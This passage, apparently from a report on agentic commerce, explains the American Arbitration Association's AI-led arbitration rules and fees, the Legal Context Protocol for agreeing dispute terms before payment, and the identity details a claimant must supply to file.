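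The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US provider of private dispute resolution, has started using AI to decide cases more cheaply. Its AI arbitrator began with construction disputes between two parties that can be settled on documents alone, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February, apply to any two-party case on its online platform:

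1. The claimant files a short description of the dispute and pays $2,500.
2. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process and respond.
3. Each side submits its arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each step.
4. The AI summarises the arguments and evidence, and the parties comment on the summaries.
5. The AI drafts a decision. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite it, and then signs it.

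A court can enforce the result. The process takes more than nine weeks if both sides use all the time allowed. For someone with an 80% chance of winning, the fee makes disputes under $3,125 not worth filing, or under $625 if the loser has to reimburse the fee. Almost every deal that agents now make with strangers is too small to be worth disputing this way.

Removing the human would make the process cheaper, but US law may not allow it. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that it is unclear how much automation the century-old federal arbitration law permits. Circle, a company that issues digital dollars, plans to have AI jurors and human arbitrators review agents' disputed work and decide whether to release the payment, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026).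 Its chief executive described the plan but didn't say the system was running yet.

Agents also need a way to agree on an arbitrator before they deal. In June 2026 the AAA and Integra Ledger, a technology company, launched the Legal Context Protocol for this purpose. An agent can retrieve the terms of a deal before paying and check them against a published hash, which the payment then records. The terms can include the governing law and a method for settling disputes, and the protocol's specification also has fields for the jurisdiction, a contact and the exact dispute clause. A buyer's agent could therefore turn down any seller whose terms offer no affordable way to complain.

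The Legal Context Protocol proves what the two sides agreed, but it "does not make an agreement enforceable", according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*. The association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol doesn't deal with model mistakes or with whether an agent had authority to agree.

### What a party has to reveal

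To file a case under the AAA's AI-led rules, the claimant has to give each side's name, email address, postal address and phone number. The claimant also needs a contract that provides for arbitration, or both sides' signatures on a new agreement to arbitrate. A buyer who knows the seller only as a wallet address can't meet these requirements.

If the seller has posted a bond or the price is in escrow, an online jury can decide a dispute between two anonymous wallets, and the contract holding the money can carry out the ruling. Fisher and McCormack (2026) argue in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that paying from a pure cryptocurrency wallet leaves "no recourse when something goes wrong", because the wallet identifies no person, company or jurisdiction. They are right about claims for damages, but they run Integra Ledger and the AAA, so they have an interest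 in selling the remedy.

Fisher and McCormack accept that the checks should match the stakes, and that a two-dollar purchase doesn't need the same checks as a five-million-euro contract. A buyer needs someone to sue mainly when it could lose more than the contract holds.

Arbitration also exposes the evidence. The drug company from earlier sections would have to show the arbitrator and the other side what it ordered and why the work fell short. The AAA promises to keep cases confidential and to limit the AI's access to the data, but a party that goes to court to enforce a decision may have to make some of that data public.

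A buyer that wants an intermediary to hold the seller's name has to arrange this before paying, because a seller that has already cheated has no reason to identify itself.
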